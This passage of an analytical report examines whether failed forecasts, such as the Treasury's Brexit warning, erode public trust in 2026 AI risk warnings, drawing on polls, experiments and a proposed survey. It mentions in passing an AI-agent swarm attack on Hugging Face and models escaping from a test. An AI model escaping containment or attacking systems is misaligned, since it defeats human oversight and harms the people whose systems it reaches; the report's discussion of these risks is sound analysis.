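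News sites soon mixed up the two men's statements. Chen (2026), in *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, attributed Hubinger's number to Coxon and attached Coxon's date to it, although the article's own summary quoted Hubinger correctly. If a 10% risk of extinction were spread evenly over ten years, the risk through 2030 would be only about 4%, so the headline more than doubled the stated near-term risk. It also brought the deadline forward by six years. If humanity survives past 2030, people will be able to cite the headline as a failed warning, though neither man gave that warning. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, was more careful, keeping the ten years and mentioning that Hubinger considered current risks low.

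On 12 September Amodei published a 3,800-word essay calling for slower development. He cited the attack on Hugging Face and worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of AI agents "could be capable of taking over the entire internet". He thought that without guardrails the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars or more, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). This is the most useful of his warnings for checking his record, because its time frame ends in September 2027. But it concerns what AI agents could do without safeguards, so if no takeover happens, he can say that they lacked the ability, that they had it and didn't use it, or that the safeguards worked.

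Altman and Musk supported Amodei's call. By Monday 14 September, share prices were falling, the United Nations human rights chief had called for urgent action, and President Trump had replied in six social media posts. He wrote that the idea of AI destroying humanity was "a HOAX", "even wilder" than "the Global Warming Scam", and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. By early November he said he did not mind guardrails, as long as they didn't leave the country far behind China.

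Trump's argument is a clear example of carry-over, since he asked people to distrust one group of experts because of another group in a different field. The evidence for global warming is strong, so his argument didn't depend on a failed warning, only on an audience that already thought climate scientists had been raising false alarms.

### The critics' case

Unlike Trump, the British science writer Philip Ball accepted in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026) that Coxon and Hubinger were sincere and that AI needs urgent legislation. He complained that nobody had asked Hubinger how he reached his number, which seemed "plucked out of thin air". When CNN asked Coxon how AI might cause extinction, he pointed to the Hugging Face attack, which involved no inside knowledge. Ball concluded that journalists were deferring to people whose industry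 had usually been wrong about the future.

He is right that Hubinger did not show the reasoning behind his estimate, and that the public can't check how accurate his past estimates were. But he goes too far when he suggests that probabilities can't be based on judgement. Superforecasters also use judgement to estimate the probability of unprecedented events, and some of them do it well. People have reason to listen to them because researchers have scored hundreds of their forecasts. Hubinger has no comparable record, so the public can learn from his 10% what a well-informed insider believes, but not much about how often such insiders are right.

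Ball's other objection comes from Jack Stilgoe of University College London, who thinks that talk of extinction may create a smokescreen, intended or not, for present harms such as fraud, deepfakes and sexual images of children. This objection doesn't depend on any prediction failing. A month later, Ball argued in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the industry had been allowed to set the terms of the debate. He noted that Coxon had said nothing new, since the philosopher Nick Bostrom published a book on the danger in 2014. Some readers will doubt warnings that are repeated without a disaster, but a 2014 warning about a danger decades away has not yet been proved wrong.

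In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an article for the British campaign Pull the Plug, the freelance writer Ioan Marc Jones (2026) listed years of alarms about lost jobs, "unimaginable risks" and loss of control, and wrote that none had come to pass. That is no longer quite true, because AI-assisted attacks are rising and models have escaped from a test. Jones also recalled a warning of a "blue-collar bloodbath", although Amodei's forecast was about white-collar jobs.

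Several of Jones's examples are broken promises, not failed warnings. Bill Gates said in 2004 that spam would disappear within two years, and Musk said some fifteen years ago that a man would walk on Mars within ten years. These reasonably count against the industry, because a habit of exaggerating could produce both the promises and the alarms. But if so, the warnings are losing credibility because of hype, and wording them better would not fix that. Jones, too, believes that a rogue AI could build bioweapons or attack critical infrastructure, and fears that constant exaggeration has made people less able to recognise a real danger.

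Much of this stems from a suspicion that warnings of catastrophe help sell AI. Serazio (2026), a communication scholar at Boston College, argued in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* that investors who have paid so much for AI need to believe it is the most powerful technology in history, and that the claim that it could end civilisation supports this belief. He thinks a warning can be true and still work as advertising. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and the Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026), a column on financial markets, also linked the warnings to those sales.

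Trump unintentionally gave the best answer to the suspicion that the warnings are advertising by asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". Warnings would also be a risky way to advertise. Shares slipped on the Monday after Amodei's essay because investors expected companies to build fewer data centres, although the losses fell on listed chipmakers and builders, and Anthropic was not yet listed. Defenders of the warnings also point out that Thomas Edison, the usual example of an inventor who frightened the public, campaigned against his rival's electrical system, not his own. The suspicion fits executives better than Coxon, who left the industry.

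Robert Shiller, a Nobel Prize-winning economist at Yale, offers the critics' best historical evidence. According to Roytburg, Shiller wrote in a June 2026 New York Times essay that people had repeatedly feared machines would destroy more jobs than they did. Journalists blamed factory machines for the 1957–58 downturn and called it the "Automation Recession", but economists later reclassified it as an ordinary recession. Shiller worries that today's forecasts could cause the slump they describe, because frightened people spend less and nervous firms stop hiring.

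If he is right, a warning about jobs can come true even if its reasoning was wrong, and you couldn't tell from unemployment figures alone. His history is also a limited guide to AI, because earlier machines each took over a narrow range of tasks and workers moved to others. The economist Christoph Herpfer draws the same reassuring lesson from radiology, but only for as long as AI can't do every part of a job, and Amodei and Suleyman expect that to change.

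These critics distrust AI warnings because of earlier AI warnings, the industry's broken promises or its financial interests, and in Trump's case because of climate science. None bases the argument on a failed official forecast like the Treasury's. Shiller comes closest to discussing past economic failures, but he writes about panics in the press and on the stage, not official forecasts.

### Forecasts that were too cautious

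Forecasts that underestimated AI progress attract much less mockery than those that overestimated it, and some were far off. In 2021, forecasters in a contest organised by the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt expected the best AI system to solve about 13% of a set of hard competition mathematics problems by the middle of 2022. The best system solved 50%. In a 2022 tournament on long-term risks run by Karger, Tetlock and others, superforecasters gave AI about a 2% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it about 9%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached that standard in July 2025.

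The same superforecasters put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at about 0.4%, far below Hubinger's figure for the next ten years alone. People who discount Hinton's warnings because of his prediction about radiologists should also discount this estimate, because the superforecasters had underestimated how fast AI would improve. Both discounts should be modest, since mistakes about a mathematics contest or hospital staffing are weak evidence about extinction.

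Hinton has erred in this direction too. When he left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers, he said he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but now thought it might take only 5 to 20.

Even recent forecasts may prove too low. In the survey that Karger and colleagues published in March 2026, economists gave on average a 39% chance to a "slow" scenario for 2030, in which AI could handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. By December 2026 the best models often finished software tasks of that length, so the software progress in this scenario has largely arrived already. The full scenario has not, because it also requires AI to match people on cost and reliability, and to unload dishwashers in some homes.

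The online archive Boys Who Cried AI, which collects failed predictions, includes only the first half of Geoffrey Hinton's remark about radiologists. Its entry, *Geoffrey Hinton*, gives 2021 as the date he predicted and omits "it might be ten years". A list of only failures makes forecasters look worse than they are, and shortening their quotations adds failures that the full quotations don't support.

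### What the defenders reply

People who take the extinction risk seriously answer that hardly anybody has predicted an AI catastrophe by a particular date and been wrong. One of them asked publicly for counterexamples in late 2024 and received none that met that standard, though most people who saw the request probably shared the concern. Musk's comment about "something seriously dangerous" is at least close to a counterexample, and its ten-year limit ended at about the time of the request. The table contains no other warning of disaster whose stated date has passed.

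The defenders think critics wrongly treat calls for caution as predictions. In March 2023 Musk and many researchers signed an open letter asking laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. Serazio compares the letter to the warnings of 2026. The signatories had not predicted that civilisation would collapse if the laboratories refused, though a reader could understandably call the letter a false alarm because the laboratories carried on and civilisation survived.

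The distinction between a precaution and a prediction is fair, but listeners can't be expected to draw it every time. In 2023 The Future Society, a policy organisation, proposed strict controls on models trained with as few as 10^23 computing operations. Companies had already released models above that level without any catastrophe. The organisation made no prediction, but a listener could reasonably infer that it thought such models might be extremely dangerous, and see that they weren't.

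Amodei argues for warning before the evidence is in because legislation takes years, and in that time AI can go from "an amusing toy" to something that transforms the world. Others add that people have warned of nuclear war since the 1960s and still find an audience, although the war has not come. That comparison is only partly reassuring, because everyone could see that nuclear weapons existed, while much of the public doubts that superintelligence ever will.

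If few AI risk warnings have failed because few named a date, the people who gave them can't claim a good record either. The defender who asked for counterexamples accepted that it would be fair to say the movement as a whole had cried wolf if AI able to overpower humanity had not appeared within ten years, by about 2035.

In 2023, some people in the AI safety movement cautioned that emphasizing short timelines would backfire if nothing had happened by 2028. Since then, more predictions have been made with deadlines around that date. Amodei's warning about the internet, Suleyman's about office work and the scenario in *AI 2027* all have deadlines in 2027. Amodei's estimate for AI that builds its successor runs to January 2028, and the two-year period in the NCSC's warning about attacks on infrastructure, in *Cyber chief*, ends that November.

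Most of these warnings assume that AI will keep improving very quickly. If progress slows, several will prove wrong at the same time and for the same reason. A careful listener would count that as little more than one mistake, though a hostile columnist could count five. Hubinger's estimate would still have eight years left before its deadline.

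## Whether distrust carries over to warnings about AI

The critics of the September 2026 warnings did not cite failed official forecasts. The economist Tyler Cowen made a related argument in 2023, that public health experts' failures in the pandemic should make people wary of AI experts. Researchers have barely tested whether the public reasons this way. The few relevant studies suggest that distrust of some experts can spread to others, mostly through political loyalty and doubts about honesty. There is no sign in American polls that past failures have made people less worried about AI.

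### Cowen's case for distrust

In a Star Tribune column also published by his university's research centre, Cowen wrote that America had botched COVID testing, kept schools closed far too long, vaccinated people too slowly and done needless economic damage, often with public health experts as the dominant voice (Mercatus Center's *AI Experts Aren't Always Right About AI*). He feared the country would repeat the mistake of "trusting the wrong experts" on AI. He did not question the intentions or technical knowledge of Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to warn about AI, but he objected that nobody had systematically weighed the dangers against the benefits lost in a pause, such as cures for cancer. He also thought that predicting how AI systems would keep each other in check takes social science as well as computer science.

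This is stronger than a general complaint about experts because it suggests a cause of error that the two groups could share. People who study a danger may concentrate on preventing it and neglect the downsides of prevention. If that is true of both epidemiologists and AI researchers, the correlation between their reliability should be well above the illustrative 0.2 used earlier, and one group's failure should greatly reduce trust in the other. The argument applies more to advice, such as a call to pause AI research, than to factual claims, such as a report that a model escaped from a test.

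Cowen's own list doesn't fit the argument very well. Botched tests and slow vaccination were cases of doing too little about a danger, and only the school closures and economic damage suggest too much caution. A historian of science agreed in Scientific American's *Expert Opinion Can't Be Trusted if You Consult the Wrong Sort* that the United States had asked the wrong experts about the pandemic, but concluded that scientific experts mostly get things right.

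Cowen also admits that people's views on AI usually follow from their prior beliefs, and he lists his own. He thinks that decentralised societies are fairly robust and that intellectuals "can too easily talk themselves into pending doom". Someone with those beliefs would doubt AI warnings even if public health experts had handled the pandemic perfectly. His column is therefore weak evidence that the pandemic changed anyone's mind about AI, including his own.

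### Evidence that distrust spreads between experts

The largest relevant study is about epidemics before COVID-19. *Revenge of the experts* (Eichengreen, Aksoy and Saka, 2021) combined a 2018 survey of more than 75,000 people in 138 countries with records of epidemics since 1970. It compared people who had lived through an epidemic between the ages of 18 and 25, when political and social attitudes tend to form, with others in the same country. People with the highest exposure were 11 percentage points less likely to trust scientists than people with none. On average, 76% of respondents trusted scientists. More than half of the sample had no exposure, so the 11-point gap is an extreme case.

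The loss of trust seems to have extended beyond scientists who study disease, since interviewers had asked about scientists in general. But exposure had no clear effect on trust in science itself, in doctors and nurses, or in hospitals. If people generalise by professional label, a failed Treasury forecast might reduce trust in economists as a group but not in AI researchers. A government body such as the AI Security Institute would be more likely to lose trust, because its staff and the Treasury's are all "officials".

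The survey also measured trust in scientists' honesty and ability separately. The estimates imply that the most exposed people were about 11 points less likely to trust university scientists to be open about who pays for their work, but only about 5 points less likely to trust scientists to find out accurate information. Exposure to an epidemic seems to have raised more doubts about scientists' honesty than about their skill. The overall loss of trust came from people who had studied science only in primary school or not at all.

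The study measured exposure to epidemics, not expert failure. Eichengreen and colleagues had no data on what scientists said during each outbreak, so they can't tell whether people were reacting to wrong predictions, public disagreements or a frightening year. Still, the distrust lasted for decades and affected behaviour, since exposed people were less likely to have vaccinated their children.

Failed promises may also damage trust in a whole field. *Below the Surface* (2026), a paper on trust in science, argues that when researchers keep announcing revolutions that never come, people become disappointed in science as a whole. The paper also attributes much of the loss of trust to political disputes over particular topics, which would limit how far the distrust spreads. Neither claim is based on new measurements, and both concern promises rather than warnings.

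Two experiments come closest to showing how an opinion formed on one subject affects judgements on another. In *Epistemic spillovers*, Marks, Copland and colleagues (2019) had Americans sort coloured shapes into "blaps" and "not blaps", and answer political questions in between. After each answer, participants saw the response of one of four advisers, which were computer programs presented as people. On the shape questions, they also saw whether the adviser was right. They then rated each adviser's skill with shapes and chose whose answers to see in a further round. They expected a bonus for doing well, so they had a reason to pick the most accurate adviser. The table shows the results for the 97 people in the first experiment.

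| Adviser's political agreement with the participant | Adviser's accuracy on shapes | Rated skill with shapes (0 to 100) | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 75 | 33% |
| 80% | 50% | 69 | 30% |
| 20% | 80% | 63 | 24% |
| 20% | 50% | 56 | 13% |

Political agreement raised an adviser's rating by 12 or 13 points, about twice as much as being right 80% of the time instead of guessing. Participants rated an adviser who guessed but shared their politics above an accurate one who didn't. Ratings in the second experiment, with 101 people, followed the same pattern.

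Marks and colleagues kept only people who had correctly identified which advisers shared their politics, about 60% of those who started. These people were probably thinking about politics more than most listeners would. The study shows how political agreement affects trust in an adviser on other subjects, but it doesn't show how failure does, because no adviser failed at one subject before speaking about another.

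Political agreement can also matter more than qualifications. In a later study described by UC Irvine, people trusted a mechanical engineer who shared their views on abortion as much as a medical doctor whose views they didn't know. They trusted a doctor who disagreed with them no more than an engineer with little relevant experience.

If the public treats warnings the same way, the Treasury's forecast may have done less damage by being wrong than by being associated with one side of the referendum. A Leave voter could distrust an AI expert who sounds like a Remain campaigner even if the predicted recession had happened. The failed forecast could still matter if it strengthened the belief that such experts are on the other side.

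No known experiment tests whether a failed economic forecast affects how people respond to an AI warning. The epidemic study did not measure a failure, and the shape experiments did not include a failure in another field. The remaining evidence is about how people respond to AI itself.

### What Americans say about AI

The latest AP-NORC poll surveyed a random sample of 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September 2026, two weeks after President Trump called fears of AI a hoax. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States and 8% too slowly. According to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), 27% thought the pace was about right. The margin of error was 2.9 points.

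Before September, most Americans already thought AI was advancing too quickly. The share was 63% in February, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), and 71% in a May YouGov poll. Pew offered a "not sure" option, which 16% chose, so small differences between these polls mean little.

Americans also lean towards worry on more general questions about AI. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys for Our World in Data, a research website, and found more negative than positive views in all of them, though the size of the gap varied with the wording. In a June survey of 3,488 adults by the Pew Research Center (2026), 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle option, equally concerned and excited.

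Wording matters even more when pollsters ask about human survival. Roser reports a September poll by Quinnipiac University. YouGov asked about technology in general. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reported on 3,008 registered voters.

| Source | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Roser | They were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
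| YouGov | They were somewhat or very concerned that a technology would end the human race | 41% |
| Jain | Humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |

These answers are compatible, because a person can be somewhat concerned about a danger she considers unlikely, just as she can insure her house without expecting a fire. The 73% therefore shows that most people don't dismiss the danger, but it doesn't show that they believe Evan Hubinger or anyone else who has given a numerical estimate of the risk. People also give the danger little priority. In Jain's poll, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their top two issues.

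All these polls cover Americans, most of whom probably never heard of the Treasury's Brexit forecast. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026), a Gallup report on 37 countries, found more optimism than concern about AI, although Western countries were more worried. American opinion is therefore a poor guide to the rest of the world.

### Whether concern fell after predictions missed

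A simple cry-wolf theory predicts that people will worry less about AI after earlier warnings fail. Hinton's first deadline for replacing radiologists passed in 2021, and Elon Musk's ten-year limit for "something seriously dangerous" passed in 2024, but concern did not fall after either. The share of Americans telling Pew they were more concerned than excited rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, after ChatGPT had made AI familiar. It was 50% in 2025 and 52% in 2026. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 55% said AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from April 2025, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026).

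This is weak evidence against carry-over, for the same reason that a stable trend in trust is weak evidence about the Treasury. Few people had heard of Hinton's or Musk's predictions, so few could have held the failures against them. AI also became much more capable over the same years and people began to use it at work, which could have raised concern by more than any failed warning lowered it. Direct experience seems a likely cause, since Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that Americans were using AI more than they had a year earlier and liked it less. They didn't feel better informed, as 45% said they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI, compared with 47% the year before (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026).

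Party loyalty may be starting to matter more. In a YouGov poll at the end of May, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly (YouGov, 2026). In the AP-NORC poll four months later, the figures were 76% and 54%. Trump's "hoax" posts came between the two polls. The gap grew from 5 points to 22, though part of the change may come from differences in the pollsters' methods. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) also shows a split, with 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans calling the risks of AI very serious.

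If Trump did change Republicans' minds, his comparison with climate science may have worked through the kind of carry-over Marks and colleagues studied, in which people judge speakers by their political side. But more than half of Republicans still thought AI was developing too fast, so the comparison can't have persuaded most of them that there was nothing to worry about.

### Experiments with AI warnings

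Researchers have tested whether AI warnings still influence people. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, run in the first half of 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly Americans and some Britons. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the tone the same, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times.

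The headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, the increase was 0.31, which could be due to chance once the researchers allowed for the number of tests. People therefore still responded slightly to AI warnings in 2024. The study can't show whether they would have responded more if economists or AI researchers had a better track record, because no group learned about anyone's track record.

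Hoes and Gilardi also tested the worry that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. They found no consistent sign that the catastrophe headlines made people less worried about those harms, which participants rated as more likely than catastrophe. This partly answers Jack Stilgoe's objection, although it doesn't show whether legislators or journalists get distracted.

The date in a warning about AI job losses seems to make little difference to how people respond. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults in March 2024, according to ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears*. They randomly assigned people to read either no forecast or one that "transformative AI" would cause job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060. The study's abstract, in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), reports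 that earlier dates generally did not make people more concerned about losing jobs. Nor did they raise support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Reading any of the three forecasts raised concern about unemployment but didn't change what people wanted the government to do. The university's press release, UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, reports that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, so any effect of the date was small.

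This result may have causes other than distrust of forecasts. Menon and Zhang link it to earlier research, unrelated to failed predictions, in which people who felt closer to a risk did not necessarily support policies against it. A person may also accept a forecast and still think that retraining won't help. The result suggests that people who warn about AI gain little by giving an early date and lose trust if the date passes without the predicted change. The date in the 2026 forecast has already passed, so Menon and Zhang could question the same people again to see whether those who read it give less weight to a new AI forecast, though many have probably forgotten it.

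People with no settled opinion can still change their views substantially. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people who attended an event at Harvard. Their median estimate of the risk that advanced AI poses to humanity's existence rose from 50% to 70%. Among those who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. Among self-described experts, nobody raised it and 20% lowered it. The audience had chosen to come, there was no control group, and Soares works for an institute that campaigns about this risk. The study shows that an interested audience doesn't dismiss such warnings, but it provides no evidence about people who stayed away.

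### Worry about AI and distrust of those who warn

Distrust of officials can coexist with fear of AI, and may even increase it. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control, but 39% said neither party could be trusted to do a good job with AI. Someone who thinks the government is incompetent has reason to doubt its warnings, but also to fear that nobody competent will control AI. If the fear outweighs the doubt, a failed official forecast could leave that person more worried about AI. Polls of concern about AI therefore can't show how credible people find those who warn about it.

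The available polls don't measure whom people believe when someone warns about AI. Fox News asked voters who should oversee AI, and 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. Voters who chose the industry may value its knowledge, or may just distrust the government more. No institution had a majority, and the answers don't show whose warnings people would act on.

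People who do explain their doubts often question the speaker's motives or character, as Serazio and Jones did. A commentary in Undark asked "why Dr. Frankenstein is holding the pitchfork" and suggested that companies find it cheaper to discuss a hypothetical threat than to deal with the harms they already cause. Such doubts would remain even if every past forecast had been correct.

In *The AI Panic and the Hunt for Reliable Narrators*, published by the political website Talking Points Memo in October 2026, the writer called the values of the leading thinkers on extinction risk questionable and their reasoning sloppy. He would not take their word for "really anything", but he accepted that the risks might be real. A friend had pointed him to a report by the RAND Corporation, a research institute with long ties to the US government, and he found much of its advice sensible before noticing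 that its footnotes overwhelmingly cited the people he distrusted.

Here distrust carried over through citations. The writer had no complaint about RAND's own record, but he discounted its analysis because it relied on sources he had already rejected. A safety institute could lose credibility the same way if it drew its estimates from a small group of researchers. Independent evidence, such as the institute's own tests, would limit the damage.

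### An experiment that would measure carry-over

Researchers could use a single online survey to measure how much distrust carries over to AI warnings, adapting the measure of credibility that McMahon and Rholes used for central banks. Participants would first read a short text and then estimate the chance that an AI-assisted cyberattack will cut off power or water to at least 100,000 British homes within five years. They would then read that the AI Security Institute puts the chance at 60%, and could revise their estimate. The researchers would invent the 60% figure and tell participants so at the end. They would measure the institute's credibility as the share of the gap between participants' first estimates and 60% that the revisions close.

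Researchers would randomly assign people to one of four texts.

- The first group reads about how the Treasury is organised, with nothing about forecasts.
- The second reads that in May 2016 the Treasury warned of a recession after a vote to leave the EU, and that no recession came.
- The third reads that the same report warned of a 12% fall in the pound, and that the pound was down 13% after a year.
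- The fourth reads Hinton's 2016 prediction about radiologists, including his "it might be ten years", and what has happened since.

The main comparison is between the second and third groups. Both read about the same source, document and referendum, so any difference should come from whether the warning failed. Comparing only with the first group would confuse the effect of failure with the effect of reminding people about Brexit. The fourth group shows, for comparison, how much a failed AI prediction by somebody else lowers the institute's credibility. If Hinton's failed prediction lowers it and the Treasury's failed warning doesn't, distrust spreads within a subject but not between subjects.

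The sample has to be large because carry-over is probably small. Suppose people start at 20% on average, and the institute's credibility is 0.40 in the third group, so that they end at 36%. Suppose also that final answers vary between people by a standard deviation of 15 points, after allowing for where each person started. To detect a drop in credibility to about 0.36, which moves the average answer by 1.5 points, or a tenth of a standard deviation, researchers need about

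$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{0.1^2} \approx 1{,}570$$

people in each group, or about 6,300 in all. This gives an 80% chance of finding a drop of that size at the usual 5% significance level. Hoes and Gilardi recruited more people than that across their three experiments, so the number is realistic.

In the earlier illustration, a failed flat prediction and a correlation of 0.2 cut trust in AI experts from 50% to 42.5%. If credibility fell in the same proportion, from 0.40 to 0.34, the experiment would almost certainly detect the drop. At a correlation of 0.1, it would detect the resulting drop only about three times in five. If the groups did not differ, the researchers could typically rule out a drop larger than about 0.03, which would still be a useful result.

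Many British adults already know that the recession never came, so the text would only remind them of it. They may have lowered their trust years ago, in which case the experiment would underestimate the carry-over. Researchers could avoid this by repeating the survey with Americans, few of whom remember the forecast. But Americans would lack the political feelings that may make the distrust carry over in Britain, so the two surveys would measure slightly different things. In Britain, the researchers should also record how people voted in 2016. Detecting a difference between Leave and Remain voters would take about four times as many participants as detecting an overall effect of the same size, so a survey of 6,300 could only find a large difference.

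To help explain the result, the researchers should ask participants separately whether they think the institute is competent and whether they think it believes its own warning, because a failed forecast might damage one opinion and not the other. They should also question everyone again a month later with a new AI warning. In the Bundesbank survey, the small gain in trust from learning the ECB's true record disappeared within a month, and a loss that fades as quickly would matter much less to anyone who has to warn about AI over many years.

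## How governments, labs and safety institutes can warn about AI

Until somebody runs such an experiment, people who see a danger in AI must decide how to describe it without knowing how much earlier failed warnings reduce public trust in theirs. Many experts are tempted to say nothing, because that is the only sure way to avoid a false alarm.

### The case against silence

*Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) reports ten studies of this temptation, with 5,342 participants. In one, 397 Americans imagined that they were experts on biological risks who saw a 5% chance of a dangerous new virus within three years. They could warn society and recommend a $10 billion vaccine, which would prevent all the harm if the virus came and go to waste if it didn't. Half would have to warn under their own names, and the other half could stay anonymous. Everyone was told that decision-makers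 would take the warning seriously. Willingness to warn averaged 4.56 out of 7 for named warnings and 5.25 for anonymous ones.

The warning was worth giving. If the virus would kill two million people, a 5% chance means 100,000 deaths on average, so the vaccine would cost $100,000 for each life saved. American regulators routinely accept costs of several million dollars per life saved.

Some participants may simply have disliked publicity, so another study compared two storms that would kill about the same number of people on average. One had a 1% chance of killing 100 million people, and the other had a 99% chance of killing one million. The 539 participants said they would be more willing to give up a quarter of a month's income to warn anonymously about the unlikely storm than about the likely one. Similarly, when 500 AI researchers considered two AI risks that were equally important to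 prepare for, they worried more about being criticized for warning of the unlikely, severe one.

Their fear seems justified. In another of the studies, judges and lawyers thought a decision to warn was harder to justify if the harm did not occur, even though the person who warned could not have known that it wouldn't. But all these situations were hypothetical, and the effects were moderate. Participants in the role of virus experts leaned slightly towards warning even under their own names.

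Staying silent about a risk protects an individual expert from blame better than it protects an institution. When inflation surged after 2021, few people could have named an economist who had kept quiet, but most knew that controlling prices was the Bank of England's job, and public satisfaction with the Bank fell sharply. A safety institute is in a similar position, and people would question its purpose if an AI disaster came without a warning.

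Caviola and colleagues suggest letting experts warn anonymously. This would protect them from blame, but it would also hide their record and interests, which listeners need to judge the warning. A safety institute could solve this problem by checking contributors' identities and giving each a permanent code name. It could then publish their estimates with their type of employer and score the estimates as events unfolded. Another suggestion is to ask experts for estimates on a regular schedule, so that nobody has to volunteer an alarm. Nobody seems to have tested such a schedule, but the studies found that people were much more willing to warn of an unlikely disaster if others had already done so.

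### Institutions that have to keep warning

The Bank of England has to explain its interest rate decisions several times a year, so it can't stay silent. After the inflation surge, it asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. He concluded in his April 2024 report that the Bank's forecasts had become much less accurate, but that other central banks had made similar mistakes.

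Bernanke advised the Bank of England to give less prominence to its central forecast. That forecast assumes interest rates will follow the path financial markets expect, even if the Bank's committee expects something else. This assumption had produced the two-year recession in the November 2022 projection. He also recommended publishing scenarios to show how the Bank would respond if the economy took a different course. In May 2025 the Bank published two alongside its main forecast. In one, nervous households and firms spent less and inflation fell faster. In the other, inflation lasted longer because past price rises fed into wages and prices.

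Scenarios help the public understand why the Bank might change course, but the Bank learned in 2022 that they don't determine the headlines. Bernanke also wanted to drop the fan charts, whose shaded bands showed how likely different outcomes were. He thought they told the public little, which may be true, but a scenario without a probability can't be wrong, so the Bank can't build a track record with it.

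The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for the world's governments, expresses probabilities in words with fixed meanings. "Likely" means a chance of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "virtually certain" at least 99%, while "unlikely" means at most 33%. Separately, the panel's scientists rate their confidence in a finding from very low to very high, depending on how good and how consistent the evidence is. They can therefore distinguish a 50% estimate based on strong evidence from a guess.

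The public understands words like "very likely" less well than scientists do. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues found that readers took "very likely" to mean much less than 90%, but came closer to the intended meaning when the number appeared beside the word. They later found the same in 24 countries. A number beside the word also reaches readers who never open an appendix of definitions.

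The IPCC also made a famous mistake in its 2007 report, which put a very high likelihood on Himalayan glaciers disappearing by 2035. The claim came from a campaign group's report that relied on a magazine interview, but the likelihood wording made it look like a measured probability. In November 2009 the panel's chairman dismissed an Indian government paper with a less alarming view of the glaciers as "voodoo science". Two months later the panel admitted that the 2035 claim was poorly substantiated. A committee of national science academies then criticised IPCC scientists for expressing high confidence in statements that had little evidence.

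### How far people can check AI warnings

A warning can add to a track record only if people can check it. To check it, they need a probability, a time frame, the assumptions behind the warning and some idea of what would show it to be wrong. AI warnings vary greatly in how much of this information they include.

The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 is the closest equivalent to an IPCC assessment for AI. More than 100 experts contributed to it under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. They described an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may adopt unnecessary measures if they act early but may act too late if they wait for proof. They considered it plausible that AI progress would slow, continue or speed up sharply by 2030. They reported that experts disagree about the risk of losing control of AI, and they gave no probability of their own.

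AI companies publish risk frameworks, which list the dangerous abilities that would require extra safeguards, and system cards, which report how each new model performed in tests for those abilities. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI announced in September that its Astra model had reached the "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and that only trusted testers would get its most powerful abilities at first. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 defined that threshold as, roughly, the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. The announcement describes what a model can do now, so outside testers could check it.

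Some company statements are harder to test. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to its model Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold requiring them. The precaution was sensible and Anthropic described it honestly, but no later event could show that it was unnecessary.

The non-profit METR, which tests AI models, examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland summarised the result for Liam Byrne's parliamentary committee. White (2026) wrote in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that METR thought it likely that Anthropic's models were improving at clearly defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

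The table also covers the AI Security Institute's letter, the Prime Minister's remarks about it and two company announcements about cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online data private. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) appeared in July, and Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) issued a joint statement on 5 December.

| Warning | Probability | Time frame | Assumptions | What would show it wrong |
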